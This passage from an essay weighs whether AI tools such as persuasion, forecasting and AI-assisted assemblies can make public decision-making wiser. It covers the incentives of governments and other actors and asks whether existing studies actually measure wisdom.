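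Public deliberation attracts too little investment for the same reason that cutting emissions does. A better-informed public benefits everyone, including the rivals of whoever paid for it, whereas a campaign that persuades voters keeps the benefit. A government that gains from confusion has even less reason to fund deliberation. If critics force it to hold an AI-assisted assembly, it can choose a question that doesn't threaten it and ignore the answer.

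Other groups have better motives. Opposition parties want proof that a minister's forecasts were wrong, and courts, auditors and city councils can buy the same tools as a ministry. A government also wants good forecasts for itself, even if it would rather keep them from the public. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that cheaper persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich lobby, but they add that the companies controlling the best models could decide which causes the models can be used to promote.

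Premise 5 is therefore more convincing as a claim about incentives than about what AI can do. The forecasting results in particular suggest that AI could improve some public decisions soon. But the evidence of better governance comes from tournaments and experiments, while campaigns are already using AI to fight elections. So far, the measured harm to elections has been small, and so has the benefit to governance. The premise would become much weaker if a government bound itself to use these tools, for instance by publishing AI forecasts before each major vote and explaining any decision that went against them.

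### Measuring wisdom

Wisdom also involves choosing goals that take account of everyone affected and the long term, which better information does not guarantee. A government with perfect forecasts could use them to win an unjust war. Fairer discussion can fail too, because a group may agree to impose burdens on people who are not part of the discussion.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion and donations, forecasting tournaments measure accuracy, and Tessler and colleagues measured whether participants endorsed a statement. None of these is a measure of wisdom, because a high score on any of them is compatible with a foolish or selfish goal.

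In *Negotiating with the future* (2017), an experiment without AI, Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues in Japan had small groups choose between a larger payment for themselves and a smaller one that left more for later groups. The smaller payment was chosen by 28 per cent of groups ordinarily, and by 60 per cent when one member had to speak for the later groups. An AI system could take that role in a real negotiation and might do it more patiently than a person, but somebody would have to decide what it should say for people who don't exist yet.
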